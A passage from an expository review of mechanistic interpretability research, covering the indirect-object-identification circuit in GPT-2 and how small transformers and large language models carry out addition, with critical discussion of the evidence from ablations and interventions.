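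Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these as backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the subject. The researchers suggested that the network had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Such redundancy is a problem for any algorithm written as a sequence of single steps.

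The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, were just as puzzling, because they attend to the right name and lower its score. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the network less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a better explanation, a mechanism they call copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the network predict "love" because it is already in the text. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

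Much of their evidence comes directly from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's score is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7%, when the network is predicting the token, the head matches that prediction more strongly with the same token than with any other. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the network's predictions across web text. They don't explain what determines how strongly the head suppresses a token in a given context.

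In the IOI sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the negative heads make that prediction less likely. They do the same thing everywhere else, but it is unhelpful in this task because copying is correct. We couldn't have learned this from IOI sentences alone, where the negative heads' only visible effect is to make the answer worse.

Copy suppression also explains part of the backup effect. Once the name movers are removed, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads stop lowering "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to this. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops. It is unclear which signal causes this change, because removing the direction that represents the predicted name has little effect on most backup heads. McDougall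 and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia language models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for that part of the effect.

### Sentences in which both names repeat

If both names occur twice, step 2 removes them both and the algorithm gives no answer. Wang and colleagues tested such sentences by adding a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day." GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the middle sentence repeated the subject, this happened 0.4% of the time, so the extra length didn't cause the errors.

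The paper presents this as a successful prediction, and it shows that the network relies on repetition. But the network still gave the right name a higher probability in more than three quarters of the sentences, which the algorithm doesn't explain.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed this up with two kinds of sentence. DoubleIO adds "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so that both names occur twice. TripleIO adds another sentence about Mary, so that "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. They ran both the full network and the original circuit on 200 sentences of each kind. They also built extended circuits, which are described below. These are the logit differences:

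| Sentences | Full network | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Nainani and colleagues report that on DoubleIO the network predicts the right name over the wrong one about 89% of the time. This figure may not be the share of sentences the network gets right, because a logit difference of 2.12 also gives the right name a probability of about 89% when only the two names are compared.

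#### Why the circuit beats the network

In the second column, the circuit does better than the full network on sentences that the circuit's own algorithm can't handle. This is stranger than the first column's result, because the circuit is supposed to be a part of the network that explains the network's behaviour.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to replace every path outside it with an average. The original circuit includes only one path from the input words into the duplicate token heads, and it starts at the second mention of the subject. The subject was the only repeated name in the original sentences, so no other path mattered. In DoubleIO, the second "Mary" should also activate the duplicate token heads, but the averaging blocks it. The circuit therefore detects only the repetition of "John", and the S-inhibition heads always direct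 the name movers' attention away from "John".

They call this S2 hacking, after the usual label for the second mention of the subject. In effect, the experimenters give the circuit the answer when they choose which paths to keep. The effect is clear in S-inhibition head 8.6, which divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full network, but attends much more to "John" in the isolated circuit.

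The researchers then searched for circuits by path patching on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections for DoubleIO and 20 more for TripleIO. All the new connections start from the later mentions of "Mary". The extended circuits do worse than the original one, as they should, with logit differences a little under 80% of the network's.

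Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is true of the heads, but the result is evidence against the algorithm. The model uses the same heads on sentences where removing repeated names can't produce an answer, so the heads must be doing something other than removing repeated names, or something in addition to it.

#### What chooses between two repeated names

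The network may partly follow a different rule, which is to pick the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues describe the task this way when they explain why they chose it. On their templates, this rule gives the same answers as removing the repeated name. On DoubleIO and TripleIO, it still gives the right answer, "Mary", but it doesn't explain why the preference for "Mary" weakens each time her name is repeated, from 3.48 to 2.12 to 1.23. Neither rule alone fits the results, and the network could be combining the two kinds of information.

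We have some clues about how the network chooses. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full network, where the second "Mary" is available too. The network also does better when the indirect object comes first. Nainani and colleagues link this to head 2.2, a previous token head that responds mainly to whichever name came first. Nobody has yet combined these clues into a new algorithm and tested it by intervention.

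### A revised high-level model

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes a causal model of IOI that builds on the position and token signals. It has one variable for the subject's position and one for the subject's name. The model compares each variable with the input sentence and sets a signal to 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The output is a predicted logit difference:

0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × token signal

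Mueller and colleagues got these numbers by repeating the earlier interventions on their own dataset and fitting a line to the results. The fitted line predicts 2.82 without any intervention, 1.29 if we reverse the name, −1.19 if we reverse the position and −2.73 if we reverse both.

Unlike the three-step algorithm, this model predicts how strongly the network prefers an answer, so the usual interchange intervention accuracy doesn't apply. Mueller and colleagues instead measured the mean squared error between the predicted and actual logit differences after an intervention. They looked for the two variables in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads.

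When they swapped whole heads, the best division assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 (error 2.45) and the name to head 8.10 (error 2.82). The division isn't sharp, because head 7.9 alone did just as well for the name. DAS, which can pick out directions within the heads, reduced the errors to 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name. (On this same task, other researchers have shown that an intervention on a learned direction can succeed for the wrong reasons.)

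These errors are fairly large. If we take square roots, a typical prediction is off by about 1.5 in each case. Reversing the position changes the predicted logit difference by about 4, well above the typical error, but reversing the name changes it by only about 1.5, which is no more than the typical error. The evidence is therefore much better for the position variable than for the name. Some of the error would remain even with the right directions, because the model makes the same prediction for every sentence under a given intervention, whatever the names and wording.

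The revised model also covers less of the computation. It takes the subject's name and position from the text in a single step, without representing how the network detects repetition, and it has no variables for the backup or negative heads. It therefore can't explain how the network chooses between two repeated names. But it describes the middle of the circuit much better than the three-step algorithm, which was most clearly wrong there.

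### Other networks and another task

Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium and suspected that its behaviour was more complex. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, analyzed GPT-2 medium in full and found all the main parts of the circuit. One difference is that a negative head, 19.1, attends to the second "John" and directly lowers the score of "John", which helps with the task. This head had the largest effect on the logit difference of any head.

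They also tested GPT-2 medium on a task without people or indirect objects. The text lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same for both tasks. The network again detects a repeated word, such as "pencil", and uses it to direct the heads that copy the answer. The repetition now shows which item to choose, rather than which name to avoid as in IOI.

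GPT-2 medium gets only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of singling out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like it does in IOI, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The name movers also responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is good evidence that inhibition and copying form a general mechanism for choosing between candidates in a text, and that removing a repeated name is one use of it.

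The exact set of components is less stable, even within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports one comparison in which a circuit found on sentences with the indirect object first scored 0.87 on such sentences but 0.54 on sentences with the subject first. A circuit found on subject-first sentences scored at least 0.93 on both kinds.

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) avoids the question of which heads to include by looking for directions along which a network's internal state varies a lot between inputs and also has a large effect on the output. He applied this method to six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

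Schiffman first looked only at the final word. In each model, a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions was enough to produce the right answer, and reversing the state within it reversed the answer. But removing the subspace left the behaviour largely intact. He then added a second subspace at the second mention of the repeated name. Together the two have 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model, and removing both brought performance close to chance.

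He also fitted a linear map from the state at the repeated name to the state at the final word. When he swapped the first state, the map predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change in the second, although he had fitted it without any swaps. After translation between two models' internal states, one model's map predicted 60% of the change in the other on average, compared with 77% for a model's own map.

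Schiffman didn't need to assume the three steps, but his result has the same outline as the circuit in GPT-2 small. Information about the repetition forms at the second mention and then moves to the final word. At the second mention, he had to change both a direction shared by all sentences and the difference between the sentence's two names to reverse the answer reliably in all six models. These look a lot like the circuit's position and token signals, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate them.

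### Copying develops before suppression

The three-step algorithm describes a fully trained network. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used versions of the Pythia models saved during training to study how the behaviour develops. Early in training, these models temporarily prefer the wrong name. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters chose the right name in only 31.7% of sentences, though its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. Nine other training runs of the same model, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all had a similar dip.

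At the low point, a group of attention heads was already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the logit difference improved by 0.80. They also changed the name the heads received from the first mention of the subject, and the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name. This is good evidence that the heads copy names rather than just happening to favour the wrong answer.

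At this point, the model barely suppressed the repeated name. The head that later suppresses it most placed under 1% of its attention on the name's second mention. A thousand steps later, that share had risen to 85% and the model was beginning to recover. The network learns the part of the algorithm that outputs a name before the part that suppresses the repeated one.

To test whether the missing suppression was responsible, the researchers copied this one head's weights from the fully trained model into the early version and changed nothing else. The early model then preferred the right name in 68.7% of sentences. Across three model sizes, the transplant produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in logit difference that the rest of training brought. Other parts of the model also contribute, since the trained 160-million-parameter model still chose the right name in 78% of sentences when the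 researchers replaced the head's output with an average.

The effect of the information at the second mention also reverses during training. At the low point, replacing it with random numbers raised the logit difference by 0.92, because the repetition was leading the model to the wrong name. In the fully trained model, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 4.13. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in OLMo, another open language model, and in two separately trained copies of GPT-2. The two copies ended up with different suppressing heads, and in each copy the eventual suppressing head had almost no effect at the early stage.

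## Column addition in small transformers

The three-step algorithm for IOI gives no answer when both names repeat. Addition has a familiar procedure that works on every input, so researchers can check any proposed algorithm exactly. Children learn to write one number under the other and work from right to left. In each column they add the two digits and any carry from the column before, write down the last digit of the total, and carry a 1 to the left if the total is 10 or more. As a causal model, this has one carry variable per column:

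answer digit n = (Dn + D′n + carry into n) mod 10

carry out of n = 1 if Dn + D′n + carry into n ≥ 10, otherwise 0

Dn and D′n are the two digits in column n, where column 0 is the units column, and "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit.

The school procedure suits a transformer language model badly because the model writes its answer from left to right. The first digit of 555 + 448 = 1003 depends on a carry that starts in the units column and passes through the tens and hundreds. If the 8 were a 4, the answer would be 999. The procedure also takes one step per column, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers to compute each token.

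A carry that passes through several columns in this way is called a cascade. Long cascades are rare in random sums. Two random digits have a 10% chance of summing to exactly 9 and a 45% chance of summing to 10 or more, so a carry from the units column passes through all four other columns in about one in 22,000 five-digit sums.

### A one-layer network that fails on cascades

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a transformer with one layer and three attention heads, trained on five-digit sums. Since the network has to write the high digits first, they ruled out the human procedure and asked what any correct addition algorithm has to compute, in whatever order. For each pair of digits, they listed three quantities, given here under the names that later work used:

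- SA, the last digit of the pair's sum (5 + 7 gives 2)
- SC, which is 1 if the pair produces a carry by itself
- SS, which is 1 if the pair sums to exactly 9 and would therefore pass on a carry from its right

They expected the network to learn digit sums before carries, and during training the loss did fall first on sums without carries. The attention heads also moved through the digit pairs from left to right. They propose that three heads contribute to the thousands digit of the answer. One supplies SA for the thousands, another SC and SS for the hundreds, and the third SC for the tens. The MLP then looks up the right digit for each of the 60 possible combinations.

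The evidence for this division of labour is uneven. When Quirke and Barez replaced the output of the supposed SA head with an average, the loss on carry-free sums rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. This is good evidence about the SA head, but carry-free sums are a poor test of heads that are supposed to signal carries. Quirke and Barez also say they haven't shown experimentally that the MLP works as a lookup table.

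A better test is whether the network fails where the algorithm does. The algorithm looks only two columns to the right, so a carry can pass through one pair of digits that sums to 9 but not through two. It should therefore solve 45 + 55 = 100 and fail on 445 + 555 = 1000. The network had low loss on the first kind of sum and high loss on the second, even though the researchers had made cascading carries more frequent in the training data.

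In a 2024 follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, which they revised substantially in 2026, Quirke, Neo and Barez report 99% accuracy for the one-layer network. In their example, it answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. An algorithm with only SA and SC makes exactly this mistake. The units carry turns the tens digit from 9 to 0, but the hundreds digit stays at 9 because the tens pair produces no carry by itself. The 2023 pseudocode, which also uses SS, gives 0001. It describes the network's successes better, since the network needs something like SS to solve 45 + 55, but it doesn't match the reported error. An easy way to compare the two algorithms would be to sort the network's wrong answers by which algorithm produces them.

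### The carrying steps in two-layer networks

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, stayed closer to school addition and divided it into four steps:

1. Add the digits in each column.
2. Determine which sums are at least 10.
3. Determine which columns receive a carry.
4. Add the carried 1.

Kruthoff's main networks avoid the left-to-right problem because they process the whole question in both directions and produce all the answer digits at once. With two layers, they solved three-digit sums perfectly when the total was below 1000.

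The first layer mostly handles steps 1 and 2. Its attention heads bring together the two digits of each column. Kruthoff examined the internal states after this layer with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The states formed separate groups for column sums below 10 and sums of at least 10, with 9 as a special case. In the second layer, one attention head plays a large part in step 3, and the final MLP carries out step 4.

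The main evidence is the kind of mistake each ablation caused. Without the final MLP, the networks still got at least 90% of the digits right in sums with no carries. When only the hundreds digit needed a carry, they got that digit right 14% of the time, and the other 86% of the time it was exactly 1 too low. Without the second-layer head, which Kruthoff calls the "decision head", the networks still added every carry that a column needed, but they also added an unneeded 1 to 48% of the hundreds digits and 69% of the tens digits in sums with no carries. In one network, removing about 86 of the final MLP's 128 neurons stopped it from carrying but left everything else intact.

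These errors distinguish step 3 from step 4 more clearly than a general drop in accuracy would. But removing a component shows only that the network needs it for carrying. Showing that the decision head's output serves as a carry variable would require an interchange intervention.

The four steps also varied less between networks than their locations did. In three-layer networks, Kruthoff found no single decision head. In one two-layer network trained on less data, the first layer already moved the carry information between columns. One-layer networks never grouped sums by whether a column needed a carry, and they didn't reach perfect accuracy, which agrees with Quirke and Barez's findings.

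With totals below 1000, a carry passes through at most one pair of digits that sums to 9, so the three-digit task doesn't include the cascades that the earlier network failed on. Kruthoff's four-digit network solved cascades through two such pairs with the same division of labour. A small network that writes its answer from left to right also showed the same steps, and there is more tentative evidence of them in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

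A child who can add three-digit numbers can add six-digit numbers by repeating the same step, but networks trained on three-digit sums got only 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. Kruthoff acknowledges that "algorithm" is therefore a slightly loose term for what these networks learned. Adding just 100 six-digit sums to the training data brought their accuracy close to perfect.

### An algorithm that can wait for a carry

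For networks that write from left to right, Quirke, Neo and Barez propose an algorithm that can postpone its decision about a carry. They replace the two-valued SC with a three-valued variable, ST:

- ST = 1 if the pair sums to 10 or more, so it certainly produces a carry.
- ST = 0 if it sums to 8 or less, so it certainly doesn't.
- ST = U, for uncertain, if it sums to 9, because the outcome depends on the columns to its right.

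Nothing can carry into the units column, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0. (The printed formula, read literally, sets ST to 0 for every units pair, but the explanation below it makes the intention clear.)

A rule called TriAdd combines the values of neighbouring columns:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

Applying it repeatedly gives SV, the resolved carry out of each column:

SV0 = ST0

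SV1 = TriAdd(ST1, ST0)

SV2 = TriAdd(TriAdd(ST2, ST1), ST0)

To find a column's SV, we start at that column, move right past every pair that sums to 9, and take the value of the first pair that doesn't. Each answer digit is SA for its column plus SV from the column to its right, mod 10. The leading digit is the last SV.

For 555 + 448, the values are:

| Column | Digits | SA | ST | SV | Answer digit |
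|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | none | | | | SV2 = 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | 1 | (9 + SV1) mod 10 = 0 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | U | 1 | (9 + SV0) mod 10 = 0 |
| Units | 5 + 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The algorithm can do most of this while it is still reading the second number:

1. It reads the first 4 and pairs it with the 5 in the hundreds column. They sum to 9, so ST2 is U.
2. It reads the second 4. The tens pair also sums to 9, and TriAdd(U, U) is still U.
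3. It reads the 8. The units pair sums to 13, so ST0 is 1, and TriAdd(U, 1) is 1.

The carry into the thousands column is now settled before the network writes anything. If the last digit were 4 instead, the final step would be TriAdd(U, 0) = 0 and the answer would be 0999. Engineers use the same three-way classification in carry-lookahead adders, circuits that compute carries without going through the columns one by one.

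The order in which we apply TriAdd doesn't change the result, since TriAdd(ST2, TriAdd(ST1, ST0)) gives the same SV2. As with the three-number sums x + y + z, we can't tell from correct answers which intermediate result a network computes first. The main description of the algorithm combines the high columns first, but the pseudocode for one five-digit network starts from the tens and units. In that pseudocode, the network classifies the hundreds and tens pairs as it reads them, and classifies the thousands and ten-thousands pairs only at the equals sign. Quirke and colleagues describe the order of the ST calculations in a six-digit network as "semi-random". So the algorithm explains well how left-to-right addition is possible, but the networks don't follow the order in its main description.

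### The search through 46 networks

The 2026 version covers 46 small transformers, trained on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Nearly all have two or three layers. The researchers tested each network on a million questions and counted it as accurate if it got fewer than 10 wrong. By this standard, 29 were accurate: 13 trained only on addition, 2 trained only on subtraction, and 14 trained on both.

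They then searched the networks automatically for the algorithm's sub-tasks. The search treats each attention head or MLP at each token position as a separate node. To count as a candidate for ST, for example, a node must attend to the right pair of digits, and its output must form three clusters under PCA, one for each value. It must also come before the nodes that need its result. The researchers ablated each candidate to check that removing it affected the expected answer digits. All 27 accurate networks that do addition had every required sub-task in a suitable place.

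This agreement is partly to be expected, because any network that adds accurately has to attend to every digit pair and use the result later. The search also covered only the sub-tasks in the algorithm, so it would not have revealed a different set of variables that does the same job.

The researchers also tested one five-digit network by keeping the 48 of its 152 nodes that the search had marked as useful and replacing the outputs of all the others with averages. The network kept 94% of its accuracy. With 48 random nodes instead, it kept none, but this is a weak baseline because losing SA for a single column makes most answers wrong. A harsher ablation, which replaced the other nodes' outputs with their values on different questions, left 62% of the accuracy. Like the faithfulness test for the IOI circuit, these tests show which nodes matter but not what they compute.

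In networks trained on both operations, the same test showed that the marked nodes kept about 90% of the accuracy on addition but only 19% to 66% on subtraction, depending on the network and the sign of the answer. The search had missed several last-layer heads that deliver borrows, the subtraction counterpart of carries, and accuracy recovered once the researchers restored them. One six-digit network also relied on a shortcut that an exact algorithm would not use. If the first digit of the question was 8 or 9, it treated a positive answer as more likely before it had processed the second number.

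### A binary carry, resolved late

The strongest evidence comes from interchange interventions on four of the networks. Quirke and colleagues replaced internal states with states from questions that differed only in the carry into one answer digit. This changed that digit and no others. When the replacement came from a question with the same carry, the digit stayed the same. They also moved the state gradually from one carry value to the other, and the answer changed abruptly at a threshold. These results are what we would expect if the network adds a resolved carry, SV, to each digit sum. Several heads deliver the carry, and no single node is necessary.

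The interventions also showed two differences from the written algorithm. First, the networks compute each column's own carry early, but as a binary value, closer to the old SC than to the three-valued ST. Second, the algorithm has every SV ready by the equals sign, whereas the networks resolve cascades late, working out the multi-column carry only when they compute an answer digit that depends on it. The delay is two tokens in the five- and six-digit networks and three in the eight-digit ones. The multi-column carry comes from nodes near the end of the question, not from the equals sign, where the algorithm would have finished it.

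A binary carry can't resolve a cascade alone, because the network also has to detect pairs that sum to 9. SA already contains this information, since two digits sum to at most 18 and SA is therefore 9 only when the pair sums to exactly 9. A network that has both SA and SC can recover ST when needed, without storing it as a variable. The three clusters in the PCA plots fit a single three-valued variable, but they would also appear if a head carried SC and a separate signal for 9. The evidence is therefore better for SA and SV than for ST, the main new variable in the algorithm.

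The networks also do computations that a programmer would leave out. In the five-digit network with the published pseudocode, one node computes the carry from the tens column before the network writes the leading digit. The network could reuse that value for the hundreds digit. Patching showed that it instead makes a second, cruder estimate from the tens digits and uses the earlier value only where the two disagree. The result always equals the earlier value, so the second estimate is logically unnecessary. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the network first learned the crude estimate, which was enough for about 90% accuracy, and added the correction later.

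### How much of the algorithm came from the networks

In the 2026 version, Quirke and colleagues write, "We did not begin with an algorithm." They say they first trained accurate networks, then found recurring structure in them, and then wrote an algorithm to explain it. If so, this case is closer to the IOI circuit than to INFER.

The earlier papers suggest a more mixed history. SA and SC come from the 2023 study, which derived them from the requirements of addition. An earlier version of the follow-up also describes a first hypothesis about two-layer networks, based on the same three quantities as the one-layer account. In that hypothesis, the carry out of the tens column is:

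SC1 or (SS1 and SC0)

This always equals SV1. Quirke and colleagues later labelled the hypothesis incorrect, but it gives the right answer to every sum, so only evidence about the intermediate values could count against it. Their third hypothesis introduced the combination of ST and TriAdd, which they say they reached by repeatedly matching experimental results to mathematical operations. The basic terms seem to have come from an analysis of addition, while experiments seem to have shaped how they were combined. The latest results use a binary carry, which partly returns to the terms they started with.

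The earlier version covered 21 networks and presented three sizes of addition network as verified. The claim that the MLPs implement TriAdd was still a conjecture, and no intervention had confirmed that the networks compute a resolved carry across several columns. The later version includes evidence from interventions, which shows that the networks do compute such a carry but differ from the algorithm in its form and timing. The researchers also ran the algorithm in Python on a million sums without an error, which shows that the algorithm is correct but has no bearing on whether the networks use it.

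Knowledge of school addition also shaped the training data. Quirke and colleagues found that early networks got questions with long carry cascades wrong, so they generated more of them. One accurate five-digit network trained on fewer than a million questions. If the digits had been random, only about 43 of those questions would have contained a carry running from the units through every other column. For longer numbers, random data would have contained almost no full-length cascades.

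The extra examples were not enough without a second layer. In the earlier version, the researchers report that more cascades sped up a one-layer network's training but didn't lower its final loss. Even so, the enriched data rewarded the networks for learning exactly the part of addition that the algorithm was meant to explain. The experiments show that small transformers can learn to resolve long carries, but provide only weak evidence about what a network would learn from the sums people ordinarily write. Addition in pretrained language models has to be studied separately.

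### Other small networks that carry

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) starts from the human procedure. It divides five-digit addition into computing a base sum, making a carry and using the carry, then looks for these sub-tasks in training curves and attention patterns.

Networks that give the same answers can have very different attention patterns. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two four-layer transformers that both learned two-digit addition. In the one trained to use few attention connections, the first layer attends to the digits in each column, and the second attends to a carry only when the sum needs one. The ordinary transformer spreads its attention so widely that no such steps are visible. A hypothesis based on school addition may therefore look right or wrong depending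 on how the network was trained.

Multiplication is a harder test, because a carry can be much larger than 1. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, with carries of up to 30. Their best network got 89% of the products right when the digits had spaces between them. Without spaces, a network got 1%. The space before each answer digit gives the network a position where it doesn't also have to represent a digit, and the network encodes the incoming carry there as an angle on a ring.

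To test whether the network uses this angle, Satariyan and colleagues ran interchange interventions at these positions. They paired problems that had different carries but nearly always the same column sum (the sum of the digit products in that column before the carry is added). For the thousands digit, the answer shifted by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases. In some other columns, the effect was only partial, and the carry first appeared at the position for a neighbouring digit. The swapped state might instead contain the column sum with the carry already added, which would change the answer in the same way when the column sums match. Swapping between problems whose column sums end in different digits would distinguish this possibility from a state that contains only the carry.

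## The carry variable in large language models

The networks in the previous section were trained only on arithmetic, sometimes with extra carries in the data. A large language model learns to add from ordinary text, as a small part of learning to predict it, so it may learn a different method. Mueller and colleagues looked for the school method in two such models, Google's Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion.

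The high-level model is the school procedure for adding two numbers of up to two digits, and the variable to look for in the language model is the carry from the units to the tens.

In their worked example, the base input is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47. The base has a carry, because 7 + 5 = 12, and its answer is 42, while the counterfactual has no carry, because 0 + 7 = 7. If we run the high-level model on the base with the carry set to 0, the tens come to 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the last digit is still 2, so the output is 32. A language model with a carry variable should also output 32 when we copy the part of its state that stores the carry from the counterfactual run into the base run.

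This pair of sums lets us tell whether we copied the carry or accidentally copied another variable. Copying the tens digit of the answer would give 72, and copying the whole answer would give 77.

### Weak results in both models

Mueller and colleagues tried several ways of finding the carry, at the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. These are some of the interchange intervention accuracies, averaged over all layers, with the best layer in brackets:

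| Method | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 33% (43%) | 47% (58%) |
| Whole state | 29% (35%) | 35% (45%) |

The researchers describe the Gemma-2 results as chance-level and the Llama results as faint signs of success. Poor arithmetic can't explain the Llama scores, since the model got 96% of the additions right and the researchers dropped the rest.

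A swap with no effect would score about 25% overall, which is the baseline for reading these scores. Half of the test pairs were random, so the two sums had the same carry about half the time, and in those cases the swap should have left the answer unchanged. In the other half, the carry always differed.

A location could also pass the second half without representing a carry. One of these pairs is 27 + 64 = 91 and 21 + 60 = 81. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer to 81, which is also the second sum's answer. A location that held only the tens digit of the answer would therefore pass, and it would score around 50% on the full set. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably what DAS found in Llama's middle layers. They report total failure on the random pairs alone, so even the 65% is very weak evidence for a carry variable.

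They offer two readings. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a non-linear form that a rotation can't isolate. The shared task that Arad and colleagues describe could have tested the second reading, but it produced only one new score for the carry. A method that added a simple non-linear step to DAS averaged 53% on Llama and reached 65% at the best layer, no better than plain DAS. The same team's more flexible method did well on other tasks, but there is no score for it on this one. (Using a different kind of search, *Parasite Features* (2026) reports a carry feature in Llama that works through a spurious pathway.)

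### What counts as one symbol

The carry model starts from separate digits, but Llama reads any number up to 999 as a single token. Nothing in the input marks "17" as a 1 followed by a 7. The answer "42" is also one token, so the network never has to output a tens digit by itself. To follow the school procedure, it would have to recover the digits from what it has learned about each number, add them by column and combine the resulting digits into a single number.

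The carry model scored lower on Gemma-2, although we might expect it to suit Gemma-2 better. Gemma-2 reads and writes one digit per token, which is much closer to arithmetic on paper. It also has to write the 4 in "42" before the 2, so it needs to account for the carry early. Mueller and colleagues think the difference in tokenization probably explains the difference in results, though they don't say how. Gemma-2 is also much worse at addition and got only 65% of the sums right.

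### Adding by rotation

There are ways to add two numbers that never produce a carry. The best-known precedent comes from modular addition, in which totals wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that a small transformer trained on this task represents numbers by the sines and cosines of angles. To add two numbers, it combines their angles using identities such as:

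cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

On a circle with ten positions, for example, each step is 36°. The number 17 lands at 252°, the same place as 7, and 25 lands at 180°, the same place as 5. The two angles sum to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, or position 2, the last digit of 17 + 25 = 42. The full turn corresponds to the carry, but it can't be recovered from the final position on the circle.

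The method was later named "Clock". Networks also learn other methods for this task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can lead it to a qualitatively different algorithm, even with the same training data.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock method in three language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B. They first examined how GPT-J represents single numbers. Its internal state varies with strong periods of 2, 5 and 10, and one direction grows roughly in a straight line with the number. They added a period of 100 and fitted this formula to the state above a number a:

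helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix of fitted constants. With a single period, the formula traces an ordinary helix, a curve that circles while moving steadily along a line. The full version has four circles and one line, so it describes each number with nine quantities.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix to add, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state at that number with the state the helix formula predicts for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real state. Nine principal components gave 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect. These results are strong evidence that the network uses the helix when it adds. The helix did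 worse than principal components on some other tasks, including integer division, so it may not capture everything the network stores about a number.

They then propose that GPT-J adds as follows:

1. It represents a and b as helices above their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b.
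4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read the answer from this helix and raise its logit.

At some layers, the helix for a + b fits the state at the last token better than 27 principal components do. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found this answer helix in the other two models, and take it as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock method. But the result is stronger evidence of the answer's form than of how the network computed it, because a network that added in some other way might still represent the total in the format it uses for every other number.

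*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines the addition operation more directly, in the same Llama model in which Mueller and colleagues failed to find a carry. It describes an addition module in layer 18 that solves a separate small problem on each circle. For 6 + 8, the results are 0 on the circle of 2, 4 on the circle of 5 and 4 on the circle of 10, all consistent with 14. Llama also uses this module for calendar questions. When asked for the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

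In principle, the circle of 100 is enough to add 17 and 25, since their angles of 61.2° and 90° sum to 151.2°, the position of 42. But neighbouring numbers on this circle are only 3.6° apart. Goodfire suggests that the smaller circles help the network distinguish them, though it treats this as an open question.

Goodfire also changed the circles that represent the sum, and Llama's answer moved to the corresponding month. Goodfire had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect, and it calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". An interchange intervention would avoid such unnatural states.

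### Addition as a collection of narrow rules

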